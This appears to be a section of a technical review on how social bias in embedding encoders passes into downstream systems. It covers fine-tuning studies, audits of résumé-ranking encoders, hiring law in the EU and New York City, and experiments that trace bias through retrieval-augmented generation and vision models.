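### When training changes the encoder too

The embeddings stayed frozen in those experiments. Developers often fine-tune an encoder instead, continuing its training on task data, which changes its weights. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether bias survives fine-tuning in RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT.

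They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to spot toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the biographies, they measured bias before fine-tuning by how readily the model put "she" or "he" into sentences like "... is a nurse", rather than with WEAT. For the comments, they had it complete sentences about groups of people and scored how negative the completions were.

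Without any intervention, the bias before fine-tuning correlated with the bias afterwards, at 0.43 across the 28 occupations and 0.59 across the 50 identity terms. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction would account for, about 18% and 35%. But much of even that share came from the data used for fine-tuning. A regression that included both influences gave these estimates:

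| Task | Change in RoBERTa's original bias | Change in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | A large cut, of 0.3 in the pronoun score, went with a 0.5% rise in women's relative accuracy | 10% more "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise |
| Comments | A rise of one standard deviation in negativity went with 3.7% more false alarms | 10% more toxic mentions of a group went with 6.3% more |

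For the biographies, the effect of RoBERTa's original bias was tiny and in the wrong direction. Steed and colleagues also tried lowering that bias directly, by subtracting a gender component from RoBERTa's word embeddings. The pronoun score fell as intended, but after fine-tuning, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Subtracting 50 times as much left the pattern of gaps across occupations almost unchanged.

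This is weaker evidence against inheritance than it looks. The LEACE experiments showed that subtracting directions from a vector can leave a lot of information that a non-linear network can recover, so the pronoun score might have improved more than the embeddings did. Fine-tuning could also have put the bias back.

Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They deleted the identity terms from the comments used for fine-tuning, so that the model could not learn from them that "gay" often appears in insults. In a network that started from random weights, the pattern of bias after the deletion barely correlated with the pattern before it (0.09), while in the pre-trained RoBERTa the correlation was 0.93. RoBERTa had apparently learned the association in pre-training, and fine-tuning did not remove it. However, a few mentions of a term in the fine-tuning comments were enough to give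 the random network the same biases as RoBERTa.

### Retrieval straight from the embeddings

CLIP can find photographs for a text, or texts for a photograph, with no further training. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues asked whether association scores predict what CLIP retrieves. They tested two sizes of CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2.

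In one experiment, the targets were 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and white men. The collection had only 597 original photographs, so the researchers made more by blending faces within each group. They used a version of the association test that scores one item at a time. For each image, they took its average similarity to 25 very positive words, subtracted its average similarity to 25 very negative ones, and divided by the standard deviation of the 50 similarities. They put each word in a neutral sentence, such as "This is the word happy."

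They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest sentences for each photograph from a collection covering some 20,000 words, and averaged human ratings of how positive the retrieved words were. Within each group, they calculated the rank correlation between the photographs' association scores and these averages. In other experiments, they retrieved images from text or examined which groups the model retrieved for positive and negative material.

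| Starting item and what the score measures | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|
| People, scored for positive or negative associations | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Positive and negative material, scored for associations with a group | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Check: emotional images or words, scored for positivity | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Check: people, scored for their own group | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The average across all 114 analyses was 0.83. The association scores themselves were most negative for Black women and Black men and most positive for Asian women, with white men and women in between.

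We should expect a high correlation here because both measures are computed from the same cosine similarities. A photograph that lies nearer to 25 negative words than to 25 positive ones will usually lie near other negative words too. Ghate and colleagues reply that the correlation isn't trivial, since its strength varied between groups. For example, one text-to-image correlation in BLIP-2, using scores that compared phrases for each group with positive and negative images, was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men. The lower figure shows that such a score can predict what a model retrieves only moderately well, even when the results come directly from the embeddings.

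The correlations also don't measure how differently the model treats the groups. They compare photographs within a group, such as Black women, so lighting or the shape of a mouth could produce a correlation as easily as race could. Measuring the difference between groups requires comparing their averages. For the same reason, I am wary of the finding that larger models pass on more bias. The larger CLIP also had higher correlations than the smaller one on harmless emotional images, which suggests that its similarities are more consistent, but not necessarily that it treats anyone worse.

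### Associations that a language model doesn't act on

A language model can encode a stereotype without applying it in decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, some of which signal membership of the elite. In the association test, each model was given only a surname and divided 100 points between outcomes such as more and less prestigious universities. In the decision test, it scored invented candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, and each candidate appeared once with an elite surname and once with a common one.

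Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored elite surnames 62 points higher than common ones on high status, but its decision scores for the two groups differed by only 0.01 points. For five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Association and decision effects correlated at 0.20 across the models. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.59 to 0.79, and there was hardly any decision bias to predict. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07.

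Abdullah X measured the models' answers and not their internal vectors, so it provides no direct evidence about encoders. It is relevant to systems that pass an encoder's output to a language model, because it shows that a policy can have an association available without using it in a decision. The models were given relevant evidence about each candidate, and usually explicit scoring rules. An encoder that ranks by cosine similarity has no step where it could leave an association out, so everything in the vector counts towards the ranking.

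### Whether a trained component breaks the link

Ghate and colleagues explain the conflicting results by the way people use the embeddings. On their account, bias shows up directly when a system compares embeddings as they are, and task training can obscure the link by adding new associations. The retrieval results and the fine-tuning results fit this. The full set of correlations fits less well:

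| Task | What happens after the encoder | Encoder's weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with CLIP and BLIP-2 (Ghate and colleagues) | Cosine ranking | Unchanged | 0.83 on average |
| Pronouns, matched lists (Katô and Miyao) | Trained network | Frozen | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, matched lists (Katô and Miyao) | Trained network | Frozen | −0.23 to 0.33 |
| Occupations (Steed and colleagues) | Trained classifier | Fine-tuned | 0.43 |
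| Toxic comments (Steed and colleagues) | Trained classifier | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |

The pronoun task has a substantial neural network between the embeddings and the answer, and its correlations are at least as high as those for retrieval. The hate speech detector is a simpler network, and its correlations are close to zero. A trained component alone can't explain that difference. (The rows correlate different things, from photographs to whole sets of embeddings, so small differences between them mean little.)

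The score probably predicts bias when the task depends on nearly the same comparison as the test. Retrieval by cosine similarity makes that comparison by design. WinoBias comes close, since the system has to decide whether "she" goes with "physician" or "secretary". Hate speech detection depends on many other things. The task's own data also matter, since RoBERTa's earlier associations showed most clearly once the comments no longer mentioned the groups.

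None of these studies isolates the effect of the trained component. That would require testing one encoder on one task, such as matching biographies to occupations, using cosine similarity, a classifier on frozen embeddings, and a fine-tuned model. Until someone does this, the fact that a system compares embeddings directly is a reason to take an association score more seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that the score predicts bias in use. A score for career and family words might still poorly predict how an encoder ranks job applicants, which researchers have audited directly.

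### Correlation and cause

A classifier can share an encoder's bias without inheriting it. Web pages and biographies come from the same society, so a classifier could learn from the biographies alone to recognise female nurses more often than male ones. Steed and colleagues found signs of this when they replaced RoBERTa's weights with random ones. The bias before fine-tuning changed drastically, but the gaps between occupations after fine-tuning stayed much the same.

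The experiments with altered word embeddings are better evidence of causation, because the task data stayed fixed while the embeddings changed. The strong pronoun correlations therefore suggest that models inherit bias from their embeddings, at least for the embeddings tested. It remains uncertain whether the change in bias caused the results, since an alteration can change more than the bias it targets. For instance, adding random noise to RoBERTa's embeddings also cut its accuracy on the biographies from 86.3% to as low as 78.6%.

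A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a causal link either. In English hate speech detection, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured the gap in recall, the share of hateful tweets the detector caught. A higher WEAT score went with a larger gap when they had moved the finished vectors, but with a smaller gap when they had changed the training text. Pooling the two sets of results hid both relationships.

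A developer also can't use a strong correlation to predict how much a repair will achieve. The correlation would be just as strong whether halving the WEAT score narrowed a ten-point gap between women and men by five points or by a twentieth of a point. To find out, the developer has to change the encoder and measure the whole system again, as researchers have done in later experiments on social bias.

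## Audits of embedding models that rank job applicants

In hiring, an encoder can come close to making the decision by itself. An employer embeds a job post and a pile of résumés, sorts the résumés by their cosine similarity to the post, and looks at the top of the list. A recruiter who opens only the first 50 résumés can't correct a bias that put someone in 51st place. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the combination of an encoder and cosine similarity as the core of modern systems that match candidates to jobs.

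### The same résumé under 80 names

Economists have long tested employers by sending out identical applications under different names. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan applied this method to three open encoders built on the language model Mistral 7B. They collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executive to secondary school teacher. They made 80 copies of each résumé, using 20 first names for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Every copy had the surname Williams, which Black and white Americans are about equally likely to have.

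For each job description, they selected the 10% of copies with the highest similarity. The groups had identical qualifications, so an unbiased encoder should have selected them about equally often. With three encoders and nine occupations, each comparison between groups took 27 statistical tests:

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
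| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The table's percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. A test can find a statistically significant gap even when the gap is small, so the table doesn't show how much worse a Black applicant's chances were. The first row also appears to contain an error, because 85.1% fits 23 of 27 tests, but 8.6% and 6.3% don't correspond to whole numbers of tests.

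*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data to measure this. It compared how often white men and Black men were selected for the top 50 places by one of the encoders, GritLM, and divided the lower selection rate by the higher one. The ratio averaged 0.763, or roughly 28 places against 22. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. 55% of the rankings fell below 0.8, but only 21% fell below two-thirds.

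Even those figures need a baseline, because the ratio is below 1 whichever group is ahead, and chance alone will usually put one ahead. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 50 places went to a white or a Black man, the ratio would average about 0.81. It would fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time and below two-thirds about 12% of the time. The comparison is rough, since copies of the same résumé don't reach the top 50 independently. But it suggests that the typical disparity was modest, and that its direction, which was the same in all 27 tests, is stronger evidence of bias than its size.

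Which race the encoders favored depended on the names chosen to represent each one, though. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of training text as the Black men's names, to mirror the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the encoders favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The encoders may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was. This would still harm applicants whose names are rare because few people in the country share their background, but a developer who tried to repair the encoder by removing race from it might not fix the problem.

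### Typos and line breaks

A résumé's rank can also change for reasons unrelated to race or gender. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial encoders, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They took the five résumés that an encoder ranked highest for a job post, changed the name on one to suggest a different race or gender, and checked whether it dropped out of the top five. On average, it dropped out 46% of the time.

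The controls weaken this as evidence of severe discrimination. Replacing one white woman's name with another's had a very similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of résumés from Mistral's top five, and ten typos also made a surprising difference. Most of these results come from computer-generated résumés, which were largely for technology jobs and resembled one another, so tiny changes in similarity could reorder them. Real résumés from a wider range of fields changed rank less.

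Comparing name changes in opposite directions gives better evidence of bias, since a general sensitivity to edits should affect both about equally. With Mistral's encoder, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed out 63% of the top five résumés, while the reverse change pushed out 28%. The other three encoders were more sensitive to changes from a woman's name to a man's. Among the top 10% of résumés, white men were the largest group for 73% of job posts with Mistral's encoder, while white women were the largest group for 48% with Cohere's. Because encoders can favour different groups, an employer can't assume that another company's audit applies to its own encoder.

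Seshadri and colleagues also had six language models summarise the résumés, and compared properties of the summaries such as reading ease and positivity. Changing the gender made almost no significant difference. For the worst model, changing the race made a significant difference in up to about 17% of tests, on average. They conclude that most of the bias in such a pipeline comes from retrieval. The results don't quite support ranking the two stages, because the retrieval figure is based on how many résumés leave a shortlist, and the summary figure on how many tests of the wording were significant.

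*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) reports a similar problem in ColBERTv2, a retriever that keeps a separate vector for every token and adds up the best matches. Swapping names changed a profile's score by 11.4% on average, compared with 13.7% for invented strings of letters and 1.5% for numerals. Kong used only five pairs of each kind, and an invented string also removes a recognisable name, so the result doesn't show that the retriever is unbiased. But an auditor who tests only names can't tell whether a score changed because of identity or spelling.

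### Counting people instead of pairs

Kong's main experiment covered 55,440 name swaps, but they came from 60 names, 33 professions and 14 templates. If a retriever happens to score "Jasmine" low, it may do so in thousands of swaps, but these are still evidence about only one name. A statistical test that treats the swaps as independent will make chance differences look certain. Kong therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling whole name pairs, professions or templates.

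*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) gives an example of the error from an early version of the same audit. The audit covered six encoders and used 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions. Within each profession, Yadav calculated the cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's, and treated a higher average as less biased. A thousand men and a thousand women make a million such pairs but are still only 2,000 people. The largest profession produced about 290 million pairs. Two encoders differed by 0.0046, which is far too small to matter, but a test that treated the pairs as independent gave a p-value of practically zero.

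The correction is simple. If every vector has length 1, the average over all the pairs equals a single product:

mean of cos(m, f) = m̄ · f̄

where m̄ and f̄ are the average vectors of the men and the women. To estimate the uncertainty, Yadav redrew people at random, recalculated the two averages and repeated the process many times. To compare two encoders, Yadav used one score per profession, which leaves 28 paired observations.

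With the corrected test, distillation (training a model to imitate another model's outputs) still seemed to raise bias. The average similarity between men's and women's biographies fell from 0.776 in the original encoder, Microsoft's multilingual E5, to 0.599 in the distilled version. It fell in all 28 professions, which gives the smallest p-value the test can produce with 28 pairs (2/2²⁸, or about 0.000000007). Training the same encoder to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant lowered the average by only 0.012, which was not statistically significant.

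Yadav then re-centred the embeddings by subtracting their average from each one, and also tried removing the directions in which they varied most. The gap between the distilled and original encoders became unstable and in some cases reversed. A component shared by all the vectors raises the similarity of every pair of texts, so distillation could lower the similarity between men and women by spreading all the embeddings out. The score can't distinguish this from a change specific to gender, because it doesn't compare similarity between men and women with similarity within each group. The corrected p-value shows that the score really changed, but not that the encoder treats women differently.

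Yadav still concludes that distillation increases measured bias, partly because of a second benchmark, StereoSet. It checks whether an encoder places a stereotypical completion closer to a sentence than an anti-stereotypical one. On professions, the distilled encoder favoured the stereotype by 0.0129, a small difference that would remain significant after correcting for all 24 tests. It showed no such preference on race or religion. Yadav didn't test any rankings, so an employer can't tell from this audit whether the distilled encoder would put fewer women on a shortlist.

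Larger samples can also change an audit's result even when the test is sound. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the even-split test from the 2024 audit separately for each job post and found a significant imbalance in 3.7% of cases, averaged across the encoders. When they pooled all the posts for an occupation, as Wilson and Caliskan had done, the figure rose to 30.7%. They attribute the increase mostly to the test's sensitivity rather than to a change in who was selected.

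### Learning from biased scores

Some employers train a model to predict the scores that recruiters gave past applicants from the applicants' embeddings, and rank new applicants by its predictions rather than by cosine similarity. If those scores were unfair to women and the embeddings contain information about gender, the model can learn the same bias, even if the encoder itself doesn't favour men.

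In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine frozen encoders on 24,000 synthetic applicants. Each applicant had a short biography, structured details such as education and experience, and two suitability scores, one fair and one biased by gender. They trained small neural networks on the biased scores, because real employers seldom have fair ones, and used the fair scores to check the results.

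A network could identify an applicant's gender from embeddings of the original biographies 97% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the encoder. Removing names, pronouns and titles lowered this to between 74.5% and 80.2%, with the highest accuracy for OpenAI's larger encoder.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which the network has a second output that predicts gender. Training adjusts the shared layers to make the suitability score more accurate and the gender prediction less accurate. The encoder's weights don't change, so this is a policy-level repair. The table shows, for five of the encoders, how many of the 100 highest-scoring applicants belonged to the less represented sex (50 would be an even split).

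| Encoder | Original biographies | With adversarial training | With gendered words removed | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 19 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| BERT | 21 | 26 | 42 | 43 |
| RoBERTa | 23 | 40 | 42 | 39 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 24 | 38 | 40 | 47 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 22 | 33 | 48 | 40 |

Removing the words balanced the list more than adversarial training did for all nine encoders. Adding adversarial training after removing the words improved the balance for five encoders, worsened it for three and left one unchanged. Differences of a few people could easily be chance, so the results are a poor basis for picking the best encoder, but the large differences are more informative. With OpenAI's larger encoder and the original biographies, the network listed 96% of the men who belonged in the top 100, but only 47% of the women who did.

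Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out how much of the bias in past scores such a model will reproduce. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then added an average of b points to each man's score and subtracted the same from each woman's. If a model predicts the altered scores as well as its input allows, then

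bias = bias₀ + 2b × Δ

Here the bias is the average change in predicted score when someone rewrites an application to suggest a man instead of a woman. Bias₀ is the bias there would be with unaltered scores, and Δ is how much the rewriting raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, Δ would be 0 and the added bias would not affect this measure.

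With embeddings from OpenAI's larger encoder, Δ was 0.91, so a two-point advantage for men (b = 1) adds about 1.8 points to the bias. When b reached 2.5, admitting the top 20% let in almost no women. With the unaltered scores, the model favoured women by about 0.6 points, though with a wide margin of error. Isley and colleagues suspect that the embeddings missed some qualities that mattered to the officers and were more common among women, and that the model therefore used gender as a stand-in for them.

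After signs of gender were removed from the applications before embedding, a model using the embeddings could still rank a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 81% of the time. Yet this system would automatically pass a name-swap audit, because the male and female versions of an application become identical before they reach the encoder. An employer could therefore pass the audit by removing names and still reproduce past discrimination through subtler cues.

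Isley and colleagues propose replacing the encoder's vectors with rubric scores. They drew up 396 criteria with the programme's admissions staff, and language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored each application on them. Gender was much harder to predict from these scores (62%, where 50% is chance). Models trained on the scores showed practically no bias when the researchers changed an applicant's apparent gender. They also admitted the most balanced and highest-scoring classes at every level of added bias.

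The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because it came from the same admissions process that produced the "true" scores. The researchers also added the bias artificially and studied only one programme. A rubric can't protect against bias in how admissions officers weigh legitimate criteria. If past officers undervalued public service because more women had done it, a model would learn to do the same. When Isley and colleagues simulated a bias towards economics, business and engineering graduates, most of them men, the rubric models still passed the gender-swap test, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew.

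### What the law asks of the encoder and the employer

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Employers that use them also have duties. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for recruitment until December 2027 at the latest, so the current version of the Act may give a different date.

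Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on what it is for. A product that uses an encoder to sort applicants can be a recruitment system, even though an encoder published for general use isn't one.

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since 2023 to automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) criticises the law for letting firms that also use human decision-makers judge for themselves whether they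 must disclose anything.

These ratios usually come from real applicants, who differ in qualifications as well as in race and sex. A low ratio may therefore reflect the applicant pool, and a tool may treat equally qualified people unequally and still produce an acceptable ratio. The ratios also don't show whether a disparity comes from the encoder or another part of the tool.

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of these models must give technical documentation to companies that build on them. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A bare encoder generates none of these, so by this test it normally falls outside the rules, however much computing power went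 into it. GritLM is a borderline case because its developers trained it to generate text as well as embeddings.

The classification affects who has to supply information. The Act requires companies that sell components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so a company that builds a hiring product on a free, open-source encoder may have to find the encoder's biases itself.

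## Experiments that trace social bias from the encoder to the whole system

Most systems are more complex than a hiring tool that ranks by cosine similarity. They have a language model or another trained network between the encoder and the user, and that network has its own biases. To find out which part causes the bias in the output, researchers have changed one part at a time and measured the whole system again.

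### A retriever in 120 versions

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) traced social bias from the encoder to the output of a whole retrieval-augmented generation system. They chose questions with acceptable answers on both sides, so that a system could be biased without being wrong. The gender task had 145 test questions, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and the language model had to give one name. The political task had 200 questions, and the model chose between a liberal and a conservative answer.

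They scored every part of the system on the same scale:

b = average of (b₁ − b₂)

For the gender task, b₁ is 1 if a text is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and b₂ is defined the same way for men. A text only about women scores 1, a text only about men scores −1, and a text about both or neither scores 0. For the political task, positive scores are conservative and negative ones are liberal. The encoder's score, E, comes from the top document it retrieves for each question. L is the score of the language model's answers without any document, and R is the score of its answers with the retrieved document in the prompt.

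Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did most of the judging. It agreed with human annotators on the leaning of political documents 60% of the time, but the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time.

The encoder was GTE-base, a small model with 109 million parameters. It was initially biased towards men (−0.25) and liberal views (−0.43). The researchers gave it further contrastive training that moved the embeddings of questions closer to those of documents about women or with conservative views, and further from those of documents about men or with liberal views. By varying the amount of training and blending the new weights with the old ones, they made 60 versions for each task. They then picked 20 per task, spread evenly over the range of bias, and connected each to six language models, which gave them 240 RAG systems.

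### The linear model

For each language model, the bias of the answers rose roughly in a straight line with the bias of the encoder. Kim and colleagues describe the relation as

R = s · E + L + ε

where s is the language model's sensitivity to the retrieved documents, and ε covers other influences, such as documents that don't fit the question.

Suppose, using invented numbers and setting ε to zero, that a language model leans towards men, with L = −0.6, and its sensitivity s is 0.8. A neutral encoder would leave the answers at −0.6. To bring them to zero, 0.8 × E must equal 0.6, so the encoder has to favour women strongly, with E = +0.75. If s were only 0.5, E would have to be +1.2, which is above the maximum of +1. Even an encoder that retrieved only pages about women would leave the answers at −0.1.

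Both situations occurred in the experiments. Most of the systems needed an encoder biased in the opposite direction, and for Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B, which the researchers tested in addition to the main six, no encoder could remove the political bias. The table gives some of the main results:

| Task | Language model | Answers without documents (L) | Answers with the original encoder (R) | Encoder bias that brings R to zero |
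|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gender | Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gender | Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 |
| Politics | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Politics | Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Politics | Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Politics | Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

An encoder with 109 million parameters can offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion because it only has to choose the text that goes into the prompt, not change what the language model has learned. If someone asks for a famous athlete and the prompt contains a page about Simone Biles, her name is an easy and correct answer. Training each version of the encoder took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The questions made the bias easier to offset, though, because the language model had no reason to reject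 either kind of answer. An encoder would probably have less influence on a question where the model was confident of a single correct answer.

The term ε matters more than its description suggests. For Llama 405B on politics, a line through the two points in the table (R = −0.47 at E = −0.43, and R = 0 at E = 0.04) has a slope of about 1, which gives R ≈ −0.04 for a neutral encoder (E = 0). Without ε, the equation would give R = −0.81. So ε must be about 0.77, nearly as large as the language model's own bias and in the opposite direction.

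The prompt may be part of the reason. In the political task, only prompts with a document told the model to base its answer on the context. With both the document and the instruction, the model's own leaning almost disappeared. A developer therefore can't calculate the right encoder bias from L and s alone, and has to measure the complete system with several encoders.

This experiment is still much better evidence of inheritance than the correlations between association tests and task results, because only the encoder changed and the line gives the size of the effect. Retrieval quality, which the training might also have changed, stayed about the same. The encoders that balanced the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528 on a set of standard retrieval tests, compared with 0.526 for the original.

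Kim and colleagues also changed the bias by strengthening the part of each question's embedding that points towards the word "female". Bias in the answers again followed a roughly straight line, although retrieval became much worse. Since two quite different changes to retrieval had similar effects on the answers, the likely cause is the bias of the retrieved documents. However, they retrieved only one document per question, so the line might look different in systems that give the language model ten documents.

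### Whether a deliberately skewed encoder is aligned

On the gender task, Llama 405B gave its most balanced answers with an encoder that had a bias of +0.32. If each document the encoder retrieved were about one man or one woman, 66 of every 100 would be about women. An audit of the encoder alone would find a clear bias, but reducing that bias to zero would make the chatbot's answers less balanced.

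One can call this encoder aligned relative to its use, because it does what the developer wants in this system, but it is hard to call it aligned in any other sense. An ordinary search engine that used it would produce rankings that favour women for no good reason. The language model is also as biased as before, so its preference for men would return whenever the chatbot answered without retrieving anything.

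The balance can also disappear when the developer replaces the language model. On politics, the best encoder for Mistral had a bias of 0.53, and the best one for Llama 405B had 0.04. If the slope for Llama 405B is about 1, connecting it to Mistral's encoder would move its answers to roughly +0.5, so they would lean conservative about as strongly as they had leaned liberal with the original encoder. A developer who upgrades the language model for unrelated reasons could easily cause this without noticing.

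Small changes to the mix of documents affect the answers less. Kim and colleagues built a collection of 352 documents, half about men and half about women, and varied the proportions. The balance of the answers changed linearly with the balance of the collection, except when the encoder was very heavily skewed. With an encoder chosen for the even split, the answers stayed nearly balanced after small changes to the collection. They repeated the experiment with 2,564 political documents and got similar results.

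Zero may not be the right target, either. The score is an average over all questions, so a system that named only men as physicists and only women as dancers could score zero while reproducing a stereotype on every question. Tuning the encoder to a single number doesn't settle whether the aim should be balance overall, balance within each subject, or something else.

### Tracing bias inside an object detector

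The parts of a vision model exchange long lists of numbers instead of readable documents. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used causal mediation analysis to trace gender bias through these numbers in GLIP, a model that finds objects in a photograph from a text list of object names. GLIP has an image module, a text module and a fusion module that combines their outputs.

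They measured how often GLIP reported an object that wasn't there, such as a handbag, in photographs of men and in photographs of women. The bias score is the sum of the differences over all objects:

bias = Σ | false positive rate for men − false positive rate for women |

On MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the score was 1.434 over 66 objects, or an average difference of about two percentage points per object. Since the differences can't cancel out, chance alone produces a positive score. When the researchers compared two random halves of the photographs of men, the score was 0.278, and when they did the same for women, it was 0.359. On a second collection, PASCAL-SENTENCE, the score was 0.763, compared with 0.341 and 0.381 for the random splits, so a good part of the bias measured there could be noise.

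To trace the bias, the researchers ran GLIP on each photograph with the person masked out and recorded the values in a chosen part of the network. They then ran it on the original photograph but replaced that part's values with those from the masked run. Any change in the bias score is the indirect effect, meaning the effect that passes through that part. To measure the direct effect, they ran GLIP on the masked photograph while holding that part at its values from the original photograph.

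In the image module, attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the picture, carried about 53% of the effect of masking the person. Weng and colleagues conclude that this module contributes more to the bias than the fusion module does. But heads in the fusion module carried up to 0.260 of a total effect of 0.467, or about 56%, so this measure doesn't support the ranking. The two percentages also overlap, because information about the image passes through both modules in turn.

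They also tested a way to reduce bias in each module. In the image module, they averaged the photograph's features with those of a face of the opposite sex. In the text module, they averaged the original text's features with those of a version that swapped "man" and "woman".

| Change | Fall in bias, MSCOCO | Fall in bias, PASCAL-SENTENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Masking people in the photographs | 32.57% | 12.98% |
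| Replacing gendered words in the text with "person" | 15.48% | 5.64% |
| Repair in the image module | 22.03% | 9.04% |
| Repair in the text module | 7.81% | 1.18% |

Masking is a crude test of gender because it also hides clothes, posture and whatever the person is holding. With less of the image visible, GLIP may detect fewer objects that aren't there, which would lower the score for both men and women. The repair is more convincing because it changes less of the picture, and GLIP's accuracy on MSCOCO fell only from 46.6 to 46.2. However, the bias score after the repair was still 1.118, far above the scores for random splits.

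How much of the bias comes from images and how much from text depends on the task. GLIP's text input is mostly a list of objects such as forks and skateboards, which contains little information about gender, while the photographs show people, so it is unsurprising that the text module was not the main source of bias. Changing both inputs reduced bias more than changing either one alone, but less than the sum of the two separate reductions. The two inputs therefore seem to bias the system in the same direction, with partly overlapping effects.

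### Debiasing one part while the rest stays frozen

A simpler approach is to retrain one part of a model against bias, freeze the rest and see how much the bias falls. Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, tried this on CLIP and on PaliGemma 2, a multimodal language model from Google. Their main method was to train on examples that contradict stereotypes, taken from a collection of celebrity photographs with captions. They then tested whether each model could match people in various occupations with the correct gender. The gender gap is the difference between its accuracy for men and for women. These are the results for the harder test, in which each photograph shows two people:

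| Part retrained | CLIP, gender gap | CLIP, average accuracy | PaliGemma 2, gender gap | PaliGemma 2, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Text part | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Vision part | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that bias comes mainly from the vision encoder in CLIP and from the text part in PaliGemma 2. PaliGemma 2's text part is the language model that writes the answer, so the result for that system points to the policy rather than the encoder.

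The other methods support this less clearly. One selected about a third of the training examples by how stereotypical they were. It reduced CLIP's gap only from 0.30 to 0.29 when applied to the vision encoder, and increased it to 0.37 when applied to the text encoder. Another method subtracted the weight changes produced by training on stereotypical examples. On the two-person test, it gave the smallest gap (0.08) when applied to the text encoder, but average accuracy fell to 0.06, which leaves little room for a gap.

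One of the PaliGemma 2 results has the same problem. On photographs of one person, retraining the model's vision part cut the gap from 0.33 to 0.03, but average accuracy also fell, from 0.63 to 0.40.

The size of the parts may also matter. PaliGemma 2 has 2.5 billion parameters for text and 0.5 billion for vision, so retraining the text part gives the training procedure many more parameters to adjust. Kavuri and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the larger improvement. If so, the result shows where the bias is easier to correct, not necessarily where it came from.

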